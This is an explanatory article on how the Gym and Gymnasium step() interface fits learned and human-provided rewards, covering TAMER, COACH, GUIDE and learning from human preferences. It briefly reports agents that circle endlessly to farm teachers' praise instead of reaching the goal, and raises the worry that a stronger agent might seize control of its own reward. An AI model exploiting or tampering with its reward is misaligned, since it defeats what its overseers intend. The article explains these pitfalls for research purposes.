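# Learned and human-provided rewards in the Gym and Gymnasium step() interface

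## What the step() interface assumes about reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Everything outside the agent is called the environment, which can be a video game, a simulated robot or a web browser. When the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent learns by adjusting its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its total reward over time.

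In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a Python library with a small set of calls that any environment could offer and any learning algorithm could use. Greg Brockman and colleagues presented it in *OpenAI Gym* (2016). It became the field's de facto standard, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues recount in *Gymnasium* (2024), their paper on its successor library. The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source reinforcement learning tools, now maintains Gymnasium, and its *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) list version 1.3.0, from April 2026.

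The central call in both libraries, step(), passes an action to the environment and returns the reward, among other things. This suits games and physics simulations, where the program that runs the environment can also compute the reward. It suits preference learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) less well, because their rewards come from people's judgements or from a model that has learned to imitate them. These judgements can arrive late, people revise them, and the agent can sometimes influence them. Anyone who builds such a system with standard tools has to fit human judgement into an interface designed for rewards that the environment computes, or work around that interface.

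### One call, five values

CartPole is the customary first example. A pole stands on a cart, the cart runs along a track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. A minimal program, cut down from the readme of the Farama Foundation's *gymnasium 1.3.0*, looks like this:

```python
env = gym.make("CartPole-v1")
obs, info = env.reset(seed=0)
# 1 = push the cart to the right
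obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(1)
```

Calling reset() begins an episode, one attempt at the task, and returns the first observation. Calling step() advances the simulation by one tick and returns five values, which the Farama Foundation defines in the reference page for *Env*, the class that every environment extends. The observation is what the agent sees. In CartPole, it is four numbers for the position and motion of the cart and pole. The reward is a number for the action just taken. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, so the total measures how long the pole stayed up. The flag "terminated" turns true when the task itself ends, for instance because the pole has tipped too far, and "truncated" turns true when something outside the task, usually a time limit, cuts the episode short. The last value, "info", is a dictionary of diagnostic information.

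Early versions of Gym returned four values, including a single flag called "done". Gym 0.26 split this flag into "terminated" and "truncated", as the Farama Foundation explains in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, because many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from it. After termination, that value is zero. After truncation, the episode could have continued, so the algorithm should estimate the rewards that the time limit cut off. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car that crosses the finish line at a speed that would wreck it a moment later. If the finish terminates the episode, the wreck never happens and doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, which is slower but safer.

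Behind the code stands a mathematical object, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and not on the earlier history; "partially observable" means that the agent may see less than the whole state. Towers and colleagues write it as a tuple of seven parts: the states S, the actions A, the transition function T, the reward function R, the possible observations Ω, the observation function O and the distribution μ of starting states. A call to reset() draws a state from μ and returns an observation of it. A call to step() with action a, made in state s, does three things:

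- it samples the next state, s′ ~ T(s, a);
- it samples an observation of that state, o ~ O(s′);
- it computes the reward, r = R(s, a, s′).

R takes states, not observations, as inputs, so the reward can depend on facts that the agent never sees. In this version R is also deterministic, so s, a and s′ together fix r. A common textbook variant draws the next state and reward together from one distribution, p(s′, r | s, a), and R(s, a, s′) is then the average reward. The variant can represent a person who gives the same move 1 on most days and 0 on others, as long as the probabilities stay fixed, but neither version can represent a person who permanently changes her mind.

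### Five assumptions

Taken together, the call and the mathematics behind it come with five assumptions about reward:

1. It comes back with the transition it judges, a transition being one move from a state, by an action, to the next state.
2. It is one number per transition.
3. It follows a fixed rule.
4. It does not depend on the learner.
5. It reaches the learner unaltered.

Some of these assumptions are firmer than others. Two are part of the signature of step(), the line of code that declares its inputs and outputs: the reward is a single number, and it comes back from the same call that takes the action. The variable numbering in *OpenAI Gym* shows this pairing: action a0 yields rew0, and action a1 yields rew1. Because step() is an ordinary function call, the program waits for it to return, and the reward must be ready by then. Env has no other method that delivers a reward later.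 An environment that is still waiting for a person's judgment can hold up the whole program, or it can return a placeholder such as zero, which the training code (the program that updates the policy) has no standard way to distinguish from a real reward of zero.

The step() interface supports what the field calls delayed reward, but not rewards that arrive after their transition has been returned. A chess environment may return 0 for every move and 1 for the move that wins. The agent then has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit, but step() still returns each reward with the transition to which the rule assigns it. The interface has no way to return an evaluation of move 12 that arrives during move 300 as the reward for move 12.

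The step() signature gives the reward the type SupportsFloat, which means any value that Python can convert to a decimal number. Python does not check this type while a program runs, so it is enforced only by type-checking tools and the arithmetic in the training code. An environment with several aims must first combine them into one number, for example by adding them up. It can report the separate terms in "info", as the Farama Foundation suggests, but a standard algorithm learns from the total. The general claim behind this practice is the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

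The formalism assumes a fixed reward function. R has no index for time or stage of training, so the same transition earns the same reward throughout training. Gymnasium's naming convention supports this assumption. Any change to an environment's behaviour calls for a new version number, such as the "v1" in CartPole-v1. In release 1.3.0, for example, the Taxi environment became v4 because one of its options had not worked as documented. Under this convention, a reward model that its developers retrain every hour would require a new environment version every hour. However, nothing in the code checks that the reward function stays fixed, and Gymnasium itself includes a tool, NormalizeReward, that rescales rewards using running statistics, so the same transition earns different rewards at different times.

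The assumption that reward is independent of the learner is weaker still. In the formula R(s, a, s′), the policy can affect the reward only through the actions it picks and the states they lead to. Brockman and colleagues wrote that Gym "does not include an agent class or specify what interface the agent should use", so an environment has no standard way to inspect the policy. But a programmer can still give it access. The Farama Foundation describes Env as a container for "arbitrary behind-the-scenes dynamics", and these could include a copy of the policy and a reward that depends on it. The formula would still formally hold if the policy were counted as part of the state, though few people who write R(s, a, s′) have that in mind.

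The formalism hardly expresses the assumption that reward is delivered unaltered, because its equations don't distinguish the reward that R computes from the reward that the agent receives. In a running system the two are separate, and the number may pass through a sensor, a file, a network connection or a person looking at a screen before it reaches the agent. Designers sometimes change it deliberately with a wrapper, which is code that encloses an environment and offers the same interface. The concern is that the agent's own actions might change it too. Later research coined the term "secure feedback assumption" for the premise that they cannot.

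Gymnasium also has a less common way to define an environment, FuncEnv, which separates the reward from the rest of the step. It replaces step() with separate functions for the initial state, the transition, the observation, the reward and the end of the episode. The reward function takes a state, an action and a next state, plus a random-number source and optional parameters. A user can therefore compute the reward for any transition, including one that never took place, whereas Env returns a reward only when the step is taken. The Farama Foundation gives planning, search and theoretical work as the reasons for this design, and Towers and colleagues add that it makes simulations easier to run on accelerator chips. Learned rewards are not among the stated aims. The optional parameters could in principle include the weights of a reward model, but the reward function is still a method of the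 environment, written by whoever writes the environment.

A change to step() itself looks unlikely, because the maintainers intended version 1.0, released in October 2024, to be "the final breaking change for the foreseeable future" (*Gymnasium v1.0*).

### Where the reward is computed

The practice of putting the reward inside the environment predates Gym, and it was always partly a convention. Textbooks count whatever the agent cannot change at will as environment, even if it is inside the same casing, so a robot's motors and sensors are environment, as are an animal's muscles. They also assign the reward computation to the environment, wherever it physically happens, on the ground that it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it. The agent may still know the reward rule. On this view, the designer stipulates that the reward is out of the agent's reach and arrives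 unaltered, but whether this holds in the finished system is a separate, practical question.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) wrote that the usual diagram, in which a "critic" in the outside world watches the agent and issues rewards, is "seriously misleading" as a picture of animals. They credited this warning in part to Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook. "Reward signals are always generated within the animal", for example by its dopamine system. They therefore divided the environment into an external part, the world, and an internal part, which contains the critic and everything else in the organism that lies outside its learning system.

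In a longer treatment, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues wrote that rewards are "abstract signals whose source and meaning are irrelevant" to the theory and its algorithms, and that the redrawn diagram does not materially change the framework. If they are right, and the mathematics does not seem to contradict them, the theory applies equally whether a learned reward is computed inside the environment, in a wrapper around it or in the training code. The location matters a good deal for the engineering, because it determines which parts of the program can read the reward, which can change it, and how soon it must be available.

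The 2009 paper also contains an experiment on choosing the reward rule. An agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its "fitness" was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward rules to find the one that led to the highest fitness. The best rule penalised thirst, although thirst did not count towards fitness. Under this rule, a hungry agent received −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every rule that beat the best rule based on fitness alone also penalised thirst, though too large a penalty lowered fitness. So the reward that best serves a designer's purpose need not match that purpose exactly. Singh and colleagues also define the optimal reward relative to a given agent, which qualifies the fourth assumption. The rule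 stays the same while the agent learns, but a designer has to know which agent will learn from it to choose the best one.

If the boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent controls, it can move. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta argues that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. Gupta is concerned with how agents build knowledge and plan. The same idea is more worrying when applied to reward, because a reward computation that a weak agent could not control may come under the control of a stronger one.

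### Preferences, reward models and RLHF

All of this assumes that somebody can write R down. That takes one line for CartPole, but nobody knows how to do it for a graceful walk or a helpful answer. Most people can still recognise these when they see them, and preference learning uses that ability. A person compares examples of behaviour, most often two short clips side by side, and says which is better. Each recorded judgement is a label. A reward model is a network that learns from many such labels to output a reward, called the learned reward. RLHF is the whole procedure of collecting judgements, fitting a reward model to them and training a policy to earn the learned reward. People also use "RLHF" more loosely for systems in which a person supplies the reward directly.

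A comparison is not yet a number, and the usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let r̂(A) be the sum of the learned rewards over all transitions in clip A, and r̂(B) the same for clip B. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

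P(A preferred to B) = exp(r̂(A)) / [exp(r̂(A)) + exp(r̂(B))]

Suppose the predicted totals are 3 and 1. The probability that the person picks the first clip is then exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)), which is about 20.09 / 22.80, or 0.88. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If they picked the first clip, the loss is about 0.13 and the network hardly changes. If they picked the second, the loss is about 2.13, and the update pushes the first total down and the second up.

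The formula depends only on the difference between the totals, because dividing top and bottom by exp(r̂(A)) leaves only that difference. Totals of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. This sometimes causes problems. Suppose the labels compare pairs of CartPole clips, each 50 steps long, and we subtract 2 from the learned reward of every step. Every total drops by 100, so the differences stay the same and the model fits the labels exactly as well as before. But an agent that used to receive 1 per step now receives −1, and it does best by letting the pole fall at once. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine which of the two rewards is right, so something else in the system has to fix the zero point.

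The labels leave a second gap, which affects the interface more directly. Each label compares two whole clips, so it can't exist until both are over, but step() must return a number for each transition before the next action. The reward model estimates that number. A clip of three transitions with a total reward of 3 may have earned 1 each time, or 3 on the first transition and 0 afterwards, and for that one comparison the formula gives the same probability either way. Only the other labels, and the patterns the network learns across them, can narrow down how much of the person's approval belongs to each step.

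## TAMER and COACH: a person gives the reward while the agent acts

A teacher (the person whose judgements define the task) who watches the agent live can judge it much sooner than one who compares finished clips. In the simplest setup, the teacher presses one key for good and another for bad, and the program turns the presses into +1 and −1. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, presented such a system, TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". This was seven years before Gym, but they had to solve the same problem that a key press poses for step().

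One of their test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. Each time step lasted about 150 milliseconds, but people need at least 200 milliseconds to react to what they see. By the time the teacher's press arrives, step() has already returned a reward for the move the teacher meant, and the car has moved on. The program could stop and wait, but teachers don't respond to most moves, so it would have to decide how long to wait for a press. Knox and Stone point out that slowing a simulation down may change the character of the task. A real helicopter cannot pause in the air to wait for feedback.

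Their other task, Tetris, shows that the difficulty depends on speed. They counted the final placement of a piece as one action, so the agent took less than one action per second, slow enough for a teacher to judge each placement before the next.

### One press, several time steps

TAMER ignores the environment's reward altogether. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's signal for taking action a in state s, and it acts on those predictions. Written for Gymnasium, with the resets left out, the loop would look roughly like this:

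```python
while training:
    h = keyboard.read()        # sum of presses since the last step
    if h != 0:
        model.update(history, h)
    action = max(actions, key=lambda a: model.predict(obs, a))
    history.add(obs, action, clock())
    obs, _, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    wait_for_next_time_step()
```

The code discards the reward from step() by assigning it to an underscore. When h is zero, the code leaves the model unchanged, because the teacher may have looked away or stopped teaching once satisfied with the result.

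The update has to work out which move the teacher meant. Knox and Stone assume that each press concerns a single recent step, and they choose a probability distribution f over reaction delays. A step's credit is the probability that it was the one the teacher meant. If the step began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it, then

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = e to x = b

For Mountain Car, TAMER treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds in the teacher's feedback as equally likely. Suppose the teacher presses the "good" key just as a step ends. The table lists the last four steps, oldest first, with invented predictions for each.

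| Time before the press | Credit | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.258 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.458 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.039 |
| 0.00–0.15 s | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model's prediction for the press as a whole is the sum of the four predictions weighted by credit: 0.375 × 0.20 + 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.225. The actual signal was 1, so the error is 0.775. Each prediction then moves by the step size times the error times its credit. With a step size of 0.2, the two oldest rise by about 0.058 and the next by 0.039. (This assumes that the four steps have no features in common. In practice similar states share features, so one press also changes the predictions for states the car has never visited.)

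The newest step gets no credit, because the teacher cannot have been reacting to it. A programmer who simply added the teacher's press to the next reward returned by step() would credit the press to that step.

The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It doesn't need random exploration as long as the teacher keeps punishing bad actions, because the predicted reward for a bad action eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one. This fails when there is a good action that the teacher doesn't know about.

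Nine people taught Tetris agents and nineteen taught Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. When Knox and Stone trained Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm, on the game's own reward, it cleared about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other methods, which search directly for a good policy, clear hundreds of thousands of lines but show no progress in the first hundred games or more. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents outperformed a Sarsa(λ) agent tuned to learn quickly. They also outperformed a second one, tuned for results over twenty episodes, but only in the first five episodes, and the two were comparable after that. The teacher's help therefore mostly speeds up early learning. Most Tetris teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could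 make the agent any better.

### Why a press is not an ordinary reward

A TAMER agent chooses its next action using only the reward it expects the teacher to give for that action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning agents maximise a sum of future rewards. Knox and Stone designed it this way because the teacher already considers an action's later effects when she rewards it. In Mountain Car, the environment's reward is −1 for every time step, whatever the car does, so an agent can learn that backing up one hill helps it climb the other only by comparing total rewards. A teacher who understands the task rewards the backing up immediately. An algorithm that also adds up her future rewards counts the later effects twice.

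The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. A reward k steps in the future counts for γ^k of its value, so at γ = 1 distant rewards count as much as immediate ones, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, as in TAMER. With coded rewards, designers rarely set γ below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) surveyed earlier systems that learned from human reward and found values from 0.7 to 0.99. Even the system with γ = 0.99 gave little weight to later rewards, because it took a step every 5 milliseconds and a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13% of its value.

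People also praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had given more praise than punishment.

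This habit causes trouble when an agent adds up rewards in a task that ends at a goal. Suppose a robot can walk in a circle and collect an average reward of 0.5 per step from its teacher. At γ = 0.99, circling forever has a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, and at γ = 1 the return is infinite. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the rewards, so the agent does best by never arriving. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem. It is the reverse of the earlier CartPole example, in which rewards shifted below zero made the agent end its episodes early.

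In the first of two tests of the idea, Knox and Stone froze the reward models of 19 Mountain Car teachers and trained a new agent on each model at a range of discount factors. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1 the agent never reached the goal with any of the 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 it reached the goal with only one. The agents did learn, since every one collected more predicted human reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The five that Knox and Stone watched were all going round in loops.

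These teachers had taught TAMER agents and might have rewarded a more far-sighted agent differently. So in the second experiment, 42 people recruited online each taught a live agent that used one of five discount factors. The agent had to cross a 30-cell maze, taking one step every 800 milliseconds. The success rate fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), although each group had only seven to ten people. Some teachers adapted their feedback, and one whose agent had γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key worked. Still, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

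With γ set to 0, the reward model contains a policy but nothing about the goal behind it, so the agent cannot plan a new route if somebody blocks the usual path. The 2014 article partly solves this by making the task continuing, so that reaching the goal no longer cuts off later rewards. With this change, an algorithm called VI-TAMER learned successfully while taking future rewards into account. According to Knox and Stone, it was the first to do so with human reward. The problem returned when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current one. The "terminated" flag can therefore determine whether a teacher's praise leads an agent towards the goal or away from it.

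### COACH: feedback that depends on the policy

TAMER assumes that a teacher's signal depends on the state and the action, as R(s, a, s′) does. Knox and Stone already suspected that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, and they chose a learning method that could follow slow changes. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested TAMER's assumption directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

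Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell by the shortest route that avoided the green cells. Each participant learned beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog avoided them by the shortest route. After every move, the participant set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise). The dog was scripted to perform at its announced level for two episodes and to take the detour in the third, whatever its level. The study measured how participants responded to the first move of the third episode, which was the same move from the same cell for everyone.

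The average response was +9.8 after two bad episodes, −18.3 after two alright episodes, and −10.8 after two good ones. So people praised or punished the same move depending on what the dog had done before, which contradicts the assumption that reward does not depend on the learner. A person can infer the policy by watching the behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage, a quantity that standard algorithms already use:

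A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows the policy from the start. The advantage of a is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better a is than the policy's usual choice. Suppose three actions in some state have Q values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the agent nearly always picks the worst action, about 0 when it nearly always picks the middle one, and about −1 once it has learned to pick the best. Teachers' feedback changes in much the same way when they praise a clumsy first attempt, then take it for granted, and later object to it.

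The dog study only partly supports this account. When the alright dog takes its usual detour, it does no better or worse than before, so the advantage of the move is zero. Participants still punished it, on average more than they punished the good dog for getting worse, though the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The experiment shows convincingly that feedback depends on the policy, but treating feedback as equal to the advantage is a modelling choice.

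Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is built on that choice. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of value, which the algorithm uses to score each transition as better or worse than expected. On average this score equals the advantage. COACH drops the critic and uses the teacher's feedback f as the score:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

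Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The fraction gives the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely, so praise raises the action's probability, punishment lowers it, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. In the simplest case, each action has its own preference score, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities with exponentials, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The score of the chosen action then changes by α · f · (1 − π). With α = 0.1, feedback of +1 adds 0.08 to the score of an action with probability 0.2, but only 0.005 if the probability is 0.95. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates converge to a local optimum.

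COACH handles delay more simply than TAMER, by applying feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. On the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the delay was six steps, or 0.198 seconds. COACH also spreads the feedback to earlier actions through an eligibility trace, a running sum of past update directions that is multiplied by a decay factor λ at each step. The robot's teacher could give +1, −1 or +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's share of the feedback halved in just under half a second. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so the share took almost four minutes to halve. Since no behaviour took more than two minutes to train, a +4 rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session.

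With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours that the teacher tried. With TAMER it learned three, including following a ball, and failed on the two that combined simpler skills. TAMER could also unlearn a behaviour because the teacher rewarded it. The teacher had first trained the robot, with many rapid presses, to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both were in view, it correctly stayed still. The teacher rewarded this with one press, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had treated the single press as a measurement of the value of staying still. Because this was much lower than the predicted value, TAMER reduced the prediction below that for driving forward. In COACH, any positive press strengthens the action. The comparison is informal, since the only teacher was one of the paper's co-authors and used training strategies that COACH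 was designed to exploit.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including ordinary reward and the advantage itself. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges under all three.

### Larger networks and a continuous signal

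These early systems relied on simple models and hand-made features. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced TAMER's linear model with a deep neural network that learned the Atari game Bowling from screen images. They also changed the update. TAMER compares a press with one weighted sum of predictions, whereas Deep TAMER compares it with the prediction for each recent step separately and minimises

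credit × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

They assumed delays anywhere from 0.2 to 4 seconds, a range more than nine times as wide as for Mountain Car. So that the agent could learn more from few presses, they stored each press with the steps it might refer to and trained on these pairs repeatedly. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played better than humans, and often better than its own teacher. Several standard methods had reached between 35 and 70 points out of 270 after days of training on the game's score. Deep COACH, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), extended COACH in a similar way and learned from raw images in Minecraft.

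In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the teacher moves a mouse pointer over a scale instead of pressing keys, and the program reads a value at every time step. Because the signal is continuous, Zhang and colleagues assume that it lags the action by a constant delay, the same in all their studies, rather than spreading credit over a window. They add the human value to the environment's reward and give the sum to a standard algorithm. This treats the feedback as an ordinary reward, which Knox and Stone had warned against. In two of the three tasks, however, the environment also subtracts 1 point per step, and the teacher's scale stops at +1, so if the two are added on those scales, the agent cannot earn a positive total by repeating a loop of actions. Fifty people took part, none of whom had designed the system, whereas most earlier studies had fewer than ten subjects. With ten minutes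 of feedback, success rates were up to 30% higher than with the same algorithm without a teacher.

While the person teaches, GUIDE also trains a network to imitate her scoring and take over when she leaves. This network learns a fixed function of state and action, so it relies on the assumption that the dog study refuted. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the recordings of the 50 teachers and found that they gave nearly identical behaviour very different scores at different times. They attribute this to shifting standards, though inattention could explain some of the variation. They therefore compare scores only within a window of ten consecutive readings, or five seconds. Each window yields 45 pairs, and the program marks the higher-scoring behaviour in each pair as preferred, or calls a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range. It then fits a Bradley–Terry reward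 model to the pairs, as other systems do with comparisons that people make after the fact. If a teacher has become stricter by the same amount towards everything in a window, the comparisons stay the same.

With the 15 teachers who had done best on cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE's imitation network in all three tasks. With all 50 teachers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in one task, a treasure hunt in a maze. Ji and Chen then had the 50 reward models vote on each pair, and this version did best in all three tasks. In the two maze tasks it also beat a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand. They did not change how GUIDE handles delay.

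All these systems treat delay as a property of human reflexes. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies people who supervise a robot and take over the controls when it errs. It points out that they are often late for other reasons, such as being distracted or waiting to see whether the robot will correct itself, and that they wait longer as the robot improves and they come to trust it. The delay then also depends on the learner, so a distribution fixed in advance cannot describe it. Late takeovers also teach less, because a driver who grabs the wheel just before hitting a tree shows how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues ask the person afterwards roughly how late each takeover was. They use the answers and the timing of the takeovers to learn a cost function that penalises the moves leading up to a takeover,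 which reduced crashes without hurting performance in simulated driving and a humanoid simulation. The person can give these answers after all the data has been collected, long after step() has returned.

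## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: labels that arrive later

COACH learns only while its teacher is giving feedback, so it is limited to tasks that an agent can learn in the time a person is willing to watch. Agents that learn Atari games from the score need thousands of hours of play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore let the agent and the teacher work at different speeds. The agent practises continuously and gets its rewards from a reward model, which a person trains by comparing pairs of short clips from that practice. The researchers ran simulated robots and Atari games through Gym, using the observations that step() returned and ignoring its reward.

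### Acting, labelling and fitting

The system runs three processes at the same time. The acting process runs the policy in the environment, scores each transition with the current reward model and updates the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The labelling process picks pairs of clips from the recorded play and shows them to the teacher to label. The fitting process trains the reward model on the labels collected so far and sends the new weights to the acting process.

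In Gymnasium, the acting process would look roughly like this. The sketch omits resets, and it updates the policy after every step, whereas the real system updates it in batches.

```python
while training:
    reward_model.load_latest_weights()
    action = policy.sample(obs)
    reward = reward_model(obs, action)
    clips.record(obs, action)
    policy.learn(obs, action, reward)
    obs, _, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
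```

As in TAMER, the underscore discards the environment's reward. The learned reward depends only on the observation and the action (in the Atari games, on the last four screen images), so the program can compute it without waiting for a person.

In one task, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has to learn to do backflips. The acting process records each observation and action in a 1.5-second clip of an attempt. Before anyone has looked at the clip, it also gives each transition a reward from the current reward model. The policy soon learns from these rewards.

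The labelling process determines whether anybody will see our clip. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the labels, and the learned reward is the average of their normalised outputs. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, computes each network's prediction of the teacher's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. This is a crude way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks picking them at random worked better. If the program keeps the pair with our clip, it turns both clips into short videos. In *rl-teacher*, an open-source version of the system, the program uploads the videos to cloud storage, and a web page displays them.

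The teacher watches the two films side by side. She presses the left or right arrow key for the better one, the up arrow for a tie, or the down arrow if she can't tell. Contractors did most of this work, taking 3 to 5 seconds per pair on average. Hopper keeps training in the meantime. According to OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took less than an hour of human time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. At that ratio, Hopper gets nearly five minutes of simulated training in the four seconds the teacher takes to answer.

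The program stores her answer with the two clips, or drops the pair if she couldn't tell. The fitting process then adjusts the reward model to make her choice more probable. If she preferred our clip, the model will give higher rewards for leaning back and kicking off once the acting process has loaded the new weights. Her answer doesn't change what the policy learned from the clip itself, because the policy has already used the old rewards and the algorithms here learn only from fresh experience. (An algorithm with a replay buffer would keep learning from the old rewards.) Every transition therefore has a reward on time, as step() requires, but that reward is a prediction of the teacher's opinion. Her actual opinion arrives too late for the transitions she judged and only improves the predictions for similar ones later.

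The fitting process uses the Bradley–Terry loss but assumes that the teacher answers at random on 10% of pairs, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. Without this assumption, one wrong key press on an obvious pair could distort the model. If the predicted totals differ by 10 and the teacher presses the wrong key, the ordinary loss is about 10, while the modified loss can't exceed −ln(0.05), which is about 3.

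The reward is non-stationary because the same transition earns different amounts as the reward model's weights change. Christiano and colleagues therefore preferred policy-gradient algorithms, which other researchers had already used successfully with changing rewards. For the robots, they chose trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. They adjusted only one setting, TRPO's entropy bonus, which is a small reward for keeping some randomness in the choice of actions. Without enough randomness, an agent that has settled into one behaviour may explore too little to detect that the reward has changed.

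OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes the reward model in rl-teacher as a component that plugs into any agent. The system, excluding the agents, is fewer than 1,000 lines of Python. The training code computes the reward, so the environment needs no method for delivering human feedback.

### Human labels, scripted labels and the true reward

Christiano and colleagues measured how much performance an agent loses by learning from labels. They took Gym tasks that already had a reward, hid this "true" reward from the agents learning from labels, and used it to score the policies. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on the true reward. They also trained agents on labels from a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, to separate the method's limits from human labeling mistakes.

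On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which makes the task easier to learn. Human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on the Ant task, where they were more useful. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright. Gym's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

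On seven Atari games, people gave 5,500 labels per game, and the results were more mixed. With 3,300 scripted labels, agents matched or came close to training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Breakout and SpaceInvaders they improved a good deal but never matched it. Human labels often worked about as well as a set of scripted labels 40% smaller. In Qbert, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent with human labels beat the comparison agent trained on the score. The comparison agent rarely passed another car by chance, so it had little to learn from, whereas people rewarded any progress towards passing.

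Each curve for human labels shows a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs, so small differences between the human-label curves and the others mean little. One of the researchers provided the human labels for two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah.

These labels cover very little of what the agent does. On Atari, each label compares two clips of 25 time steps, so 5,500 labels cover at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55%. One version of the paper's abstract puts the share at less than 1%, and in the conference version Christiano and colleagues put it at about 0.1%. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, so at 2017 prices asking for fewer labels would have saved little.

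The method is meant for tasks that have no reward function. Hopper learned from 900 labels to do repeated backflips and land upright. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned from 800 labels to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave these labels themselves. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, and OpenAI described the result as "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from labels.

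### When the labels arrive

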